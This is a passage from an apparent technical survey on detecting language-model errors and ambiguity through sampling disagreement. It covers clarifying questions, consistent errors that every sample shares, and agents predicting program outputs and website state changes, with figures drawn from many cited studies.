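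They prove that answers add no information beyond the readings if each reading has one certain answer and no two readings share an answer. When these conditions fail, answers can mislead. A model that lacks knowledge may hide the ambiguity by giving the same answer to every reading, as in the last row of the mv table. It may also suggest ambiguity where there is none by answering two equivalent clarifications differently.

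Nahum and colleagues tested the method on ordinary questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that also sampled answers. Both figures are low, but on database requests the method used only 196 output tokens per question, while a standard method that samples answers to each clarification used 5,073.

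Leaving out the answers can cause false alarms about outcome predictions. For example, an empty "archive" folder and one that holds only old invoices are different situations, and would be counted separately, but mv puts "reports" inside either one. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge this problem when only the immediate answer matters, but argue that a difference between readings may become important later in a conversation.

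How many readings a model can consider also depends on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film will answer consistently, even though the question is ambiguous.

The method prompts the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question repeatedly. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives that answer again. The model should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask the user if several do. This check removed many invented alternatives, but a mistake that the model makes consistently would pass it.

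In the same paper, Tang and colleagues used 100 carefully checked ambiguous questions to compare 50 samples from a model with a single request to list all plausible answers. They scored each set of answers by F1, which rewards finding the valid answers the model knows and penalizes extra ones. With GPT-5.5, the single request scored 0.68 and the 50 samples scored 0.62. With the small Qwen3-4B, the single request scored 0.23 and the samples scored 0.33. For a strong model, asking for a list of possible outcomes may therefore be a way to find situations that sampling misses, using less compute.

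*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures the value of a clarifying question by how much the reply reduces entropy. It collects answers from five different models and computes the entropy of the answer clusters, then adds a simulated user's reply to the question and computes the entropy again. For the mv command, a reply that "archive" is an empty folder might reduce the entropy from 1.30 bits to zero.

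Yang and colleagues also use entropy as a first signal when labeling whether a training example needs a clarifying question. The threshold is 0.45, and one different answer out of five gives an entropy of 0.50 in natural logarithms, so any disagreement counts in favor of asking. However, some queries with high entropy are still answerable, and some with low entropy lack essential information. A language model therefore judges separately whether the query is complete, and another model resolves any conflict between the two signals. On one test set, a model trained on labels from entropy alone decided correctly whether to ask in 74.6% of cases, compared with 79.6% for a model trained on labels from the full procedure.

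### Looking or asking

When samples disagree because a fact is missing, a warning is useful even if the model has made no error, because the agent should look or ask. The cause of the disagreement still matters, because the agent has to choose between looking and asking, and neither helps if the model misinterprets the action. Agreement among samples is also no reason to skip the check, since the samples may all rest on one reading of the wording.

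Li and colleagues tested an agent that, at each step, samples five readings of the user's goal, proposes four actions for each, and computes the entropy between and within readings. If the entropy between readings is high, the agent asks the user. If only the entropy within readings is high, it checks the database, the company's rules or its own calculations. Otherwise it acts. These entropies measure uncertainty about which action to take, so they are only indirect evidence about the reliability of outcome predictions.

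The tests simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent. The agent completed 17.4% of tasks without the system and 28.2% with it. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check facts completed 22.9%. Choosing the right source of information therefore seems to matter, although the agent still failed most tasks.

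The agent could resolve most of the uncertainty in these tasks without the user. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 uncertain steps from earlier runs, and 89.1% needed a lookup or some other check. This share overstates how often the agent lacked a fact, because it includes calculations that needed verifying (about 9% of the total).

The system needs about 30 model calls for each decision. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs only one, in which the agent rates how underspecified the request is and then proposes an action. This depends on the model detecting what the request leaves out, but asking it directly may be enough. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked about it, but otherwise answer it without mentioning the ambiguity.

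## When every sample makes the same mistake

A consistent error is a wrong prediction that all or nearly all samples share. Sampling disagreement can't reveal it, because the samples agree just as they might if the prediction were right.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of giving the same wrong prediction each time it is sampled. Ten samples will be unanimous about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a gate that requires at least 80% agreement will let the prediction through about 99% of the time. Drawing more samples makes unanimity rarer but doesn't expose the error. A thousand samples would include about 50 other answers, but they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives its main answer. The standard error of that estimate, √(0.95 × 0.05 / n), falls from 0.07 with ten samples to 0.007 with a thousand.

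A model that gives the right prediction with a probability of 0.95 would produce the same numbers. Repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives each prediction, but we have to compare the predictions with real outcomes to learn how often they are right. This is why Theorem 3.2 of Tomov and colleagues, which limits how often low-entropy predictions are wrong, requires the model's average loss.

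Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions. They took the model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning. This definition is strict, since a wrong answer that the model had a 95% chance of giving in each sample would meet it only 46% of the time. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones.

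Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when all the wrong answers in the test were inconsistent, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when all were self-consistent. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because unanimous answers have zero entropy and some right answers have higher entropy. The result about model size is more worrying because it implies that consistent errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

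### Where consistent errors come from

One cause is an error learned in training. Suppose a model has learned mostly from transcripts in which mv shows a confirmation prompt before overwriting a file, as it is configured to do on some systems. All ten samples may then predict this prompt on a system where mv overwrites the file silently.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that errors shared across samples can persist when the prompt changes. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. On 28% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, every participant who ran the question on GPT-4.1 got a confident error, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. Ding cautions that a minority of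 the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini still avoided the letter D, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Changing the order of the options between samples is therefore sensible when a prompt asks a model to choose among listed outcomes.

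A fact missing from the prompt can also cause a consistent error if the model fills it in the same way in every sample, for example if all ten mv predictions treat "archive" as a folder.

Unfamiliar environments also cause shared mistakes. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four world models that learn from games and simulated control tasks rather than from text. They trained each model in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the door. A good warning score should have been higher in the new room than in familiar parts of the maze. The entropy of the model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40 on three of the models and 0.75 on the fourth. Two of the three kinds of ensemble tested scored between 0.21 and 0.41, and the third scored between 0.33 and 0.83. The new room had familiar walls, so the models made sharp predictions about it.

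Wen and colleagues did better, with scores from 0.77 to 0.96, by training the models to estimate how much past experience supports a prediction for a given state and action. That estimate can be low even when the prediction is sharp. Language models may have a similar problem with unfamiliar tools. If a company's own "archive" command deletes the original files, a model that has seen only ordinary archiving tools could easily predict in every sample that the originals will remain.

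### Narrowing by post-training

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can narrow the range of a model's answers. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave an instruction-tuned model and its base version eight prompts that left the topic open, such as one asking the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from both models at temperature 1. In all eight domains, the tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and it covered fewer topics overall.

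Two further experiments suggest that the tuned model's topic is set before it produces the first token. In one, the researchers started the answer with a few words that the model had produced for a prompt about a specific topic. For example, they placed "Haggis is" after both an open prompt about food and a prompt asking for a description of haggis. In every domain, the tuned model's later tokens had higher entropy after the open prompt than after the specific one, as if the opening words conflicted with a topic already set. The base model showed the reverse pattern.

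In the other experiment, the tuned model answered an open prompt freely and then reported whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before the report, the researchers replaced the model's stored internal state for the open prompt with the state for a prompt about a specific topic. In all eight domains, this could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written its opening. The stored state of the prompt therefore seems to include the intended topic.

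An answer can also vary less once the model has started writing it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that tuned models' next-token predictions had three to four times lower entropy on text they had written than on other text.

These experiments show reduced variety rather than error, since no topic was wrong. The danger for outcome predictions is that a tuned model may settle on one possible situation while it processes the prompt. Sampling later tokens would then rarely produce a prediction for any other situation, even at a temperature of 1.

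### Predictions that nothing will change

In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied world-action models, which predict both a robot's next movements and the camera images that will follow. Their consistency score measures how closely the predicted images match the real ones after the robot moves, not how closely samples agree with each other. On most tasks, successful episodes scored higher than failed ones. The score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another, excluding tasks where the relationship was weak or reversed.

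On the reversed tasks, such as turning on a sink faucet, failed episodes could score as highly consistent. The robot had typically stalled, so the scene barely changed and the model correctly predicted an almost static picture. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. Across all episodes, consistency tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.35 for the two models.

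In another version, based on samples, the model predicted eight futures, a program averaged them, and the robot took the action whose predicted future was closest to the average. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. The first gain is about eight more successes in 1,200 trials, which could easily be chance.

Text predictions probably have the same bias, because nothing can happen in only one way, while a page or a file can change in many. Ten samples that predict "the page stays the same" have zero entropy, but ten that correctly predict a confirmation page may differ about its contents. An agent that prefers actions with low-entropy predictions would therefore favor actions it expects to do nothing. Grouping predictions by the decision they lead to removes some of this bias. A program can also separately check how often predictions of "no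 change" are correct.

### The "unsupervised clustering" argument

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are just unsupervised clustering. That is, the methods group a model's outputs without any information about which are correct.

Their first premise is that the methods work by clustering answers. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. Graph-based methods link answers by similarity and use the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to estimate the number of separate meanings, much as spectral clustering does. Chen and colleagues also include p(True), because a model's internal states form separate groups for answers that it rates as likely and unlikely to be true. This seems a weak reason, since they acknowledge that p(True) doesn't compare several answers, and the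 separate groups show only that the model represents its own confidence.

Chen and colleagues then argue that clustering can measure how tightly answers group together but can't show whether a group is correct. This is true, but any score computed only from a model's own outputs has the same limitation, with or without clustering. For example, a score based on the entropy of single tokens involves no clustering, and they place it outside their argument, but it can't detect a confident error either.

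Tan and colleagues' counts support the premise that models often repeat the same errors, so consistency is a poor indicator of truth.

Chen and colleagues also object that the scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold for a match. As evidence, they compared the questions that three methods rated most uncertain. Based on their figures, if each method flagged 100 questions out of 1,000, any two methods would share between 15 and 37. Two random selections would share about ten, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but not by much.

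Finally, Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Researchers therefore test whether uncertain answers are more often wrong, but for open-ended text they rely on another imperfect judge to decide which answers are wrong. This is less of a problem for outcome predictions, because a terminal or database provides the real outcome. Chen and colleagues recommend testing every method first in settings where a program can check the answer, such as running code.

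One reply is that uncertainty scores are supposed to measure a model's belief, so a score that shows high confidence in a false belief is working correctly. Chen and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research but argue that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Still, agreement correlates with correctness in many tests. Using 265,000 samples, Ding computed the correlation between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority answer was right, for twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus appeared also used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

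How useful the correlation was depended heavily on the model. The table shows how often the majority answer was wrong on GPQA.

| Model | All questions | Agreement share of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing first | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 52% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, 77% of the results passed the 0.8 agreement threshold, so high agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. In a smaller test of Anthropic's models, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

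Chen and colleagues answer that good averages hide the dangerous cases, and arithmetic supports them. When a test mixes two kinds of error, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on consistent ones. If a fifth of the errors are consistent, the overall AUROC is 0.81, which looks good even though semantic entropy is useless for that fifth. If half of the errors are consistent, the overall AUROC falls to about 0.68.

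One proposed test allows false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers and measures the share of errors caught. Under this rule, semantic entropy would catch no errors on which all samples agree, because it would also have to flag every correct answer on which they all agree. Agreement among samples is therefore a reasonable guide to which predictions to check first, but weak grounds for skipping the check before an irreversible action.

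### Changing the prompt, the model or the evidence

Rewording the question can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, then varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. For 62% of the questions, at least one variant produced the right answer. For 36%, the model stayed confidently wrong under every variant, and for the other 2% it expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim, Gal and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", although Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from sample to sample.

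The 62% figure overstates what an agent would gain, because recognizing the right answer among the variants required an answer key. The median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote would usually still be wrong, and the variation is useful mainly as a warning.

An instruction that invited the answer "I don't know" made a larger difference. When Kim and colleagues added it, the share of wrongly answered questions that showed persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4%. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

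A second model can help because it may not share the first model's mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely when one model's own samples agreed. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, don't even require the second model to write an answer. It processes the first model's answer, and the score is

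exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability that the second model gives to token t. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10, compared with 1 for an answer that the second model considers certain. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Semantic entropy did better still, but it costs far more because it requires new answers.

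Estimates of how often models share errors seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The 9.6% includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong and had few wrong options to choose from. Still, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed, about twice the rate expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links shared errors to having the same developer or architecture, and finds more of them among accurate models. Choosing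 a second model from another developer therefore helps, but stronger models may provide checks that are less independent.

A vote among models can also discard a correct answer. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

New evidence can correct an error that all the models share if it contains the missing fact. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, while other methods corrected almost none. An agent can often list a directory or do a trial run on a copy, which gives more specific evidence than a general reference source. But poor evidence can create a new consistent error. If the agent adds an outdated manual page to the prompt, all ten samples may predict the same obsolete behavior.

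## Predicting what a program will output

Program output is the cleanest setting for testing sampling disagreement. The prompt can contain the whole program and its input, running the program usually gives one result, and software can check a prediction against it exactly. When the prompt is complete and only one result is possible, disagreement can't come from chance in the outcome or a missing fact. The one-outcome theorems of Tomov and colleagues then apply, and any split among the samples means that some of them are wrong.

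### A bound from the agreement share

Two different outputs can't both be right, so at most one cluster is right. Let s(c) be the share of samples in cluster c, and let y* be the program's real output. The share of samples that are wrong is

1 − s(y*) ≥ 1 − max_c s(c)

The right-hand side is one minus the agreement share, and the two sides are equal when the largest cluster is correct. If that cluster is wrong, every sample in it is wrong, so the error rate is also at least the agreement share.

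Here is a short Python program:

```python
def f(s):
    out = ""
    for i, ch in enumerate(s):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            out = ch + out
        else:
            out = out + ch
    return out

print(f("planet"))
```

The function numbers the letters from zero. It puts each even-numbered letter at the front of the text built so far and each odd-numbered letter at the end. Python prints "eaplnt".

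Suppose six of ten samples predict the correct output, "eaplnt". Three predict "paelnt", which keeps the even-position letters in their original order, and one predicts "eapln", which stops a letter early. The agreement share is 0.6, so at least four samples must be wrong, and here exactly four are. If six samples had predicted "paelnt" and three "eaplnt", the agreement share and the entropy would be the same, but seven samples would be wrong and so would the majority answer.

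The bound therefore limits how often a single sample can be right, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to trust the majority answer. It is also no help when all ten samples agree, because the minimum error rate is then zero.

### Benchmarks and current scores

The best-known test is *CRUXEval* (2024), which contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In its output-prediction task, a model reads a function and an input and predicts the return value. GPT-4 got 63.4% right when the benchmark appeared. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.1% for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its accuracy fell to 79.1% on problems that feed one function's output into another.

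CRUXEval also asks models to find an input that produces a given output. The bound doesn't apply to that task, because several inputs can produce the same output, so two different answers can both be right.

LiveCodeBench has a similar execution task with 479 questions based on programming contests. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to track variables block by block. It reached 86.3% on LiveCodeBench and 76.9% on CRUXEval.

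High scores on short functions overstate how well models follow longer runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. Each case has a shorter and a longer run of the same program. Models predict the final output of both runs, then the values of chosen variables in the longer run, once at a point inside a loop and once just after the loop ends. In one case, the shorter run goes through the loop 5 times and the longer run 1,002 times. The models could not run code or use other tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven settings tested.

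| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

Written reasoning makes the largest difference. Longer runs are harder to predict, but Chen, Bucur and colleagues don't attribute the drop in accuracy to length alone, because a new input also changes the branches taken and the values involved. Nearly every model failed on one routine from a widely used network library. The best setting correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and the other six settings answered none.

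Simple measures of a program's complexity are poor guides to which predictions will fail. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found a weak tendency for wrong predictions to involve more decisions, such as if statements, along the path the program took. After adjusting for the type of task, Chen, Bucur and colleagues found no evidence that errors rose with the total amount of data a program held over its run. A warning score based on the model's own samples could therefore provide information that counts of loops and branches do not.

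### Which outputs models get wrong

Code world models are language models trained to predict a program's variables after each line runs. The best known is Meta's Code World Model, or CWM. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, found that CWM answered 85.0% of CRUXEval's output questions correctly and 14.2% incorrectly. On the remaining 0.8%, it exceeded its token limit because it writes out the state after every step and the runs were too long.

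Strings made up 73% of the wrong outputs but only 46% of all outputs. These figures imply that CWM got about 23% of string outputs wrong, compared with about 7% of other outputs.

To test whether strings themselves caused the errors, rather than the programs that use them, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With five nested functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data, CWM made no mistakes, though there were only ten questions for each data type. With strings, it got 75% right at two functions and 25% at five. CWM averaged 95.3% accuracy on the individual string functions, so if errors at each step were independent, it would still have got about 79% right at five.

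Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, because the same characters can form different tokens in different surroundings. For example, "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized. When a program splits "a-.-.b" at every "-.", the model has trouble finding the separator.

Other mistakes look more like slips in following the program's steps. *CodeReasoner* (2025) examined 50 failures and found that 47 occurred while the model was simulating the code's execution, after it had described the code correctly. In one of these, the model treated "biec" as if it contained the letter "a", entered a loop that Python would have skipped, and predicted "boic".

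### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

These two kinds of mistake should affect samples differently. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each of 128 steps. Only about 28% of samples will contain no slip, and the rest will probably go wrong in different places and give many different outputs. The agreement share would be low, but the most common answer could still be right. A tokenization problem could easily produce the same error in every sample, because every sample uses the same prompt. Rahmani did not report whether the string errors repeat, so this is only a prediction.

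Misleading comments are another shared cause of errors. *CodeCrash* (2025) altered CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench questions by restructuring the code or adding false statements in plain English. Accuracy on output prediction fell by an average of 23.2% across 17 models, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step.

The same study drew three answers to each question and found that overall scores varied little. When models answered without reasoning first, the standard deviation was half a percentage point or less in 300 of 357 measurements. By comparison, if a model had an even chance of being right on half of CRUXEval's questions and never varied on the rest, its score would have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Models therefore seem to have rarely switched between right and wrong answers to the same question, although a low sampling temperature could explain this.

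Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. The programs they used were the models' solutions to problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming contests. They drew five predictions for each program and test input, and reported how often a single prediction was right and how often at least one of the five was. The last column below is calculated from those two figures and gives the chance that, when one prediction is wrong, the other four are wrong too.

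| Model and training | One sample right | At least one of five right | Other four also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM, as released | 57.7% | 80.4% | 46% |
| CWM, trained to solve and predict | 80.2% | 87.2% | 65% |
| CWM, trained only to predict | 85.0% | 89.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to solve and predict | 68.4% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained only to predict | 74.6% | 86.8% | 52% |

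If CWM had the same 80.2% chance of answering every question correctly, all five samples would fail on about 0.03% of questions. They failed on 12.8%, so errors concentrate on particular questions. Further training removed many of CWM's errors, but the remaining errors were more likely to persist across samples. The same calculation for LiveCodeBench gives 39% for the released model and 67% and 64% for the two versions with further training. This resembles Tan and colleagues' finding that better models retain their consistent errors.

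But five wrong samples aren't necessarily identical. If they give five different outputs, disagreement would flag the question. We would need the answers themselves to tell which case is more common, and the scores don't include them.

### How well agreement flags a wrong output

Nobody seems to have published an AUROC for sampling disagreement on output prediction, although the test would be easy to run. Chen, Bucur and colleagues kept one answer per question and state that they did not measure how stable the answers were. *Open the Oyster*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), examines confidence on these tasks, but uses the confidence that models state in words.

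Averaged over a whole benchmark, the earlier bound implies that the mean agreement share is at least the accuracy of a single sample, so published accuracy figures give only a minimum for agreement. If GPT-5.6 Sol gave repeated answers with the same 93.0% accuracy on short runs, its mean agreement share would be at least 0.93. With the same 65.5% accuracy on values inside loops, the mean would be between 0.655 and 1. If it were 1, the model would repeat each error in every sample, and disagreement would flag none of them.

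Single-sample accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority vote either. Suppose four of ten samples are right. If the other six split into three pairs, the right answer wins the vote, but if all six agree, it loses. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that records of which samples were correct determine voting accuracy only to within wide intervals. Complete counts of each answer determine it exactly, so the paper recommends that benchmarks publish them. These counts would also be enough to compute the AUROC of entropy or of the agreement share.

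The closest evidence comes from maths problems with numerical answers. Ding compared agreement on GPQA's four-option questions with agreement on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement correlated more strongly with a correct majority on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) in all six test conditions, which covered four combinations of model and prompting style. One plausible reason is that wrong answers can scatter more widely when there are a thousand possibilities, and program outputs usually have even more possible values. But AIME was also much harder for these models, which could explain some of the difference.

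Arana and colleagues found a more modest signal on grade-school maths problems, where the entropy of five extracted numbers had an AUROC of 0.680. Their AUROC of 0.963 for instructions with a checkable constraint is less relevant here. A checker program had already marked whether each sample met the constraint, so the entropy measured disagreement about correctness itself. An agent predicting a program's output without running it doesn't have such marks for its samples.

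Ko and colleagues have come closest to a working gate for program output, though their gate uses token likelihood instead of repeated samples. Accuracy rises with their model's confidence, but the gate's threshold depends on the predicted outcome. Programs that fail usually crash within seconds, so the gate runs many predicted failures to check them. Successful programs take longer because they train a model to completion, so the gate skips more of the predicted successes. It always runs a program with a new best predicted score, however confident the prediction, and never runs one predicted to time out. Skipping predicted timeouts saves the most time per program, but it leaves wrong timeout predictions undetected.

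### Models that predict the output of their own code

A coding agent often needs to predict what its own program will do. *ReMind* (2025) found that each of five models predicted execution most accurately on code it had written itself. However, a model can predict its own program's output from the program's intended behavior. Such a prediction is right whenever the program works as intended, but it misses the bugs that the agent needs to be warned about.

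Suppose a model writes rstrip("-.") to remove the ending "-." from a string. In Python, rstrip removes every trailing character that appears in its argument, in any order, so "a..-." becomes "a" instead of "a..". A model that treats rstrip as removing the exact ending will write this bug and then predict "a.." in every sample.

Maimon and colleagues reduced this risk by making the prediction in a separate prompt, which contains the code and the test input but not the expected output or the reasoning behind the solution. They first trained models on plain-English descriptions of real program runs, then rewarded them for correct output predictions. The trained model wrote several solutions to a contest problem, predicted each one's output on the public tests, and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most. This raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points over submitting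 a single solution, though actually running the tests raised it further.

They also let CWM revise its solutions after reading its own predictions. On CodeContests, 33.3% of first attempts failed the public tests, and the model repaired about half of these. In only 1.2% of all cases, it broke a solution that had passed. So the predictions exposed many of the model's faults. The training was essential, because the same procedure lowered the success rate of Qwen3-32B, which lacked this training, from 44.7% to 34.1%. Maimon and colleagues observed that models without the training struggled to predict the outputs and ignored the feedback.

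### Running several programs and comparing their outputs

Many papers on "uncertainty in code generation" measure how far the real outputs of different programs diverge, rather than how far a model's predictions of a program's output do. A model writes several programs for the same task, and software runs them all on the same inputs. *Semantic Voting* (2026) records what each program returns on every input, or the type of error it raises, and puts two programs in the same cluster if their results match on every input. It rounds decimals to six places, an example of the fixed buckets described earlier.

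Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, so it makes sense to compare their behavior. This can work very well. On problems from CodeNet, a collection of programming exercises, the execution-based score in *Code-MUE* (2026) had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.91 across eight models, while a score based on the programs' wording had one between 0.28 and 0.49.

These figures don't measure how well a model forecasts, because the model isn't forecasting anything. It could write ten equivalent programs that all return the right answer and still be unable to predict what any of them will print. Disagreement among real outputs means that the programs differ, whereas disagreement among predicted outputs for one program means that the model is unsure what that program does. An AUROC measured on real outputs therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for predicted outputs, or the reverse.

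Real outputs can also agree and be wrong. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each program's reliability from its pattern of agreement over many random inputs, so the majority output on a particular input isn't automatically treated as correct. With GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench problems, this method reduced the average number of times correct code received misleading feedback from 113.2 to 14.0.

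The comparison also requires a safe place to run the programs, and an agent that has one should usually run its script there instead of predicting the output. Sampled predictions are most useful when no copy of the live system exists or a trial run would take too long.

### Programs with more than one possible output

Some programs print different output on different runs even when the source and the visible input stay the same. The output may depend on the clock, a random number, a server's reply, or which of two threads finishes first. The cause can be hard to spot. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may show them in a different order on each run, because Python randomizes string hashing when it starts.

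The bound from the agreement share survives in these cases but loses its meaning. Let q(c) be the probability that a run gives output c. The chance that a randomly chosen sample matches a new run is

Σ_c s(c) q(c) ≤ max_c s(c)

because the probabilities q(c) add up to one. If a program prints the result of a fair coin toss, ten samples that all say "heads" are wrong half the time, exactly as often as samples that split evenly, although the minimum error rate is 0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

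Benchmark builders mostly leave such programs out. Chen, Bucur and colleagues removed two Python programs whose output varied between runs. Repeating a run is a sensible check, but it can miss a dependence on something that rarely changes. For example, a program that prints the day of the week gives the same output every time it is run on the same day.

An agent can often make these programs deterministic by having its software fix the random seed, freeze the clock or replay a saved server reply, and include those values in the prompt. Threads are harder because the order in which they run is difficult to write down. If two threads each print a line and the order doesn't matter to the agent, the software can sort the lines before comparing predictions, so that both orders count as the same output. But if the threads update a shared total without a lock, the order can change the total, and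 sorting would not help.

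## Predicting how a website, tool or text world will change

A program's code and input can fit in one prompt, and its output is often short. But when an agent clicks a button on a website, the prompt usually leaves out some of what determines the result, and the resulting page can run to thousands of tokens, most of them unchanged. Tool calls and text games raise similar problems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model trained to predict an agent's next observation, covers seven kinds of environment. After a tool call, it predicts the tool's response, such as the contents of a file, and after a click, it predicts the state of the browser and the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its elements).

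### Facts outside the prompt

ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, shows how hidden facts can make a model's samples disagree. Kumar and colleagues explain that the game places objects at random in drawers, cabinets and other containers, and doesn't reveal what a container holds until the agent goes there. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in any of eight unsearched containers. A perfect world model should give a 1/8 chance that opening the next one reveals the apple. Its samples would disagree, with an entropy of 0.54 bits, even though its model error would be zero.

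In a company's software, the hidden facts may be among millions of records. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the world model make read-only queries to the real system before it predicts, in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*. A customer record may name an account, which may point to a policy containing the exception that decides the outcome. If each of three lookups could lead to any of ten records, using each result to choose the next read takes at most four reads, while choosing every read in advance could take more than 900 to be right 95% of the time.

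With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the world model and one simulated run per task, these queries raised success from 10% to 67% on retail customer-service tasks and from 46% to 62% on airline tasks. The lower figures are for a world model that answered from a single prompt. The rates measure task success rather than prediction accuracy, but they suggest that missing facts cause many of the failures.

### Comparing changes instead of whole pages

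Suppose an agent is about to press "Remove" beside an item in a shopping cart, and its software samples ten predictions of the next page. In seven, the item disappears and the total falls by $20. In two, the item disappears but the total falls by $12, because the cart no longer qualifies for a discount. In one, a confirmation box opens and the cart doesn't change. Each sample also describes a banner, a delivery estimate and some recommended products, and no two samples agree on all of these.

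| What the software compares | Split | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole page | Ten clusters of one | 3.32 bits |
| The change to the cart and its total | 7-2-1 | 1.16 bits |
| Whether the item is still in the cart | 9-1 | 0.47 bits |

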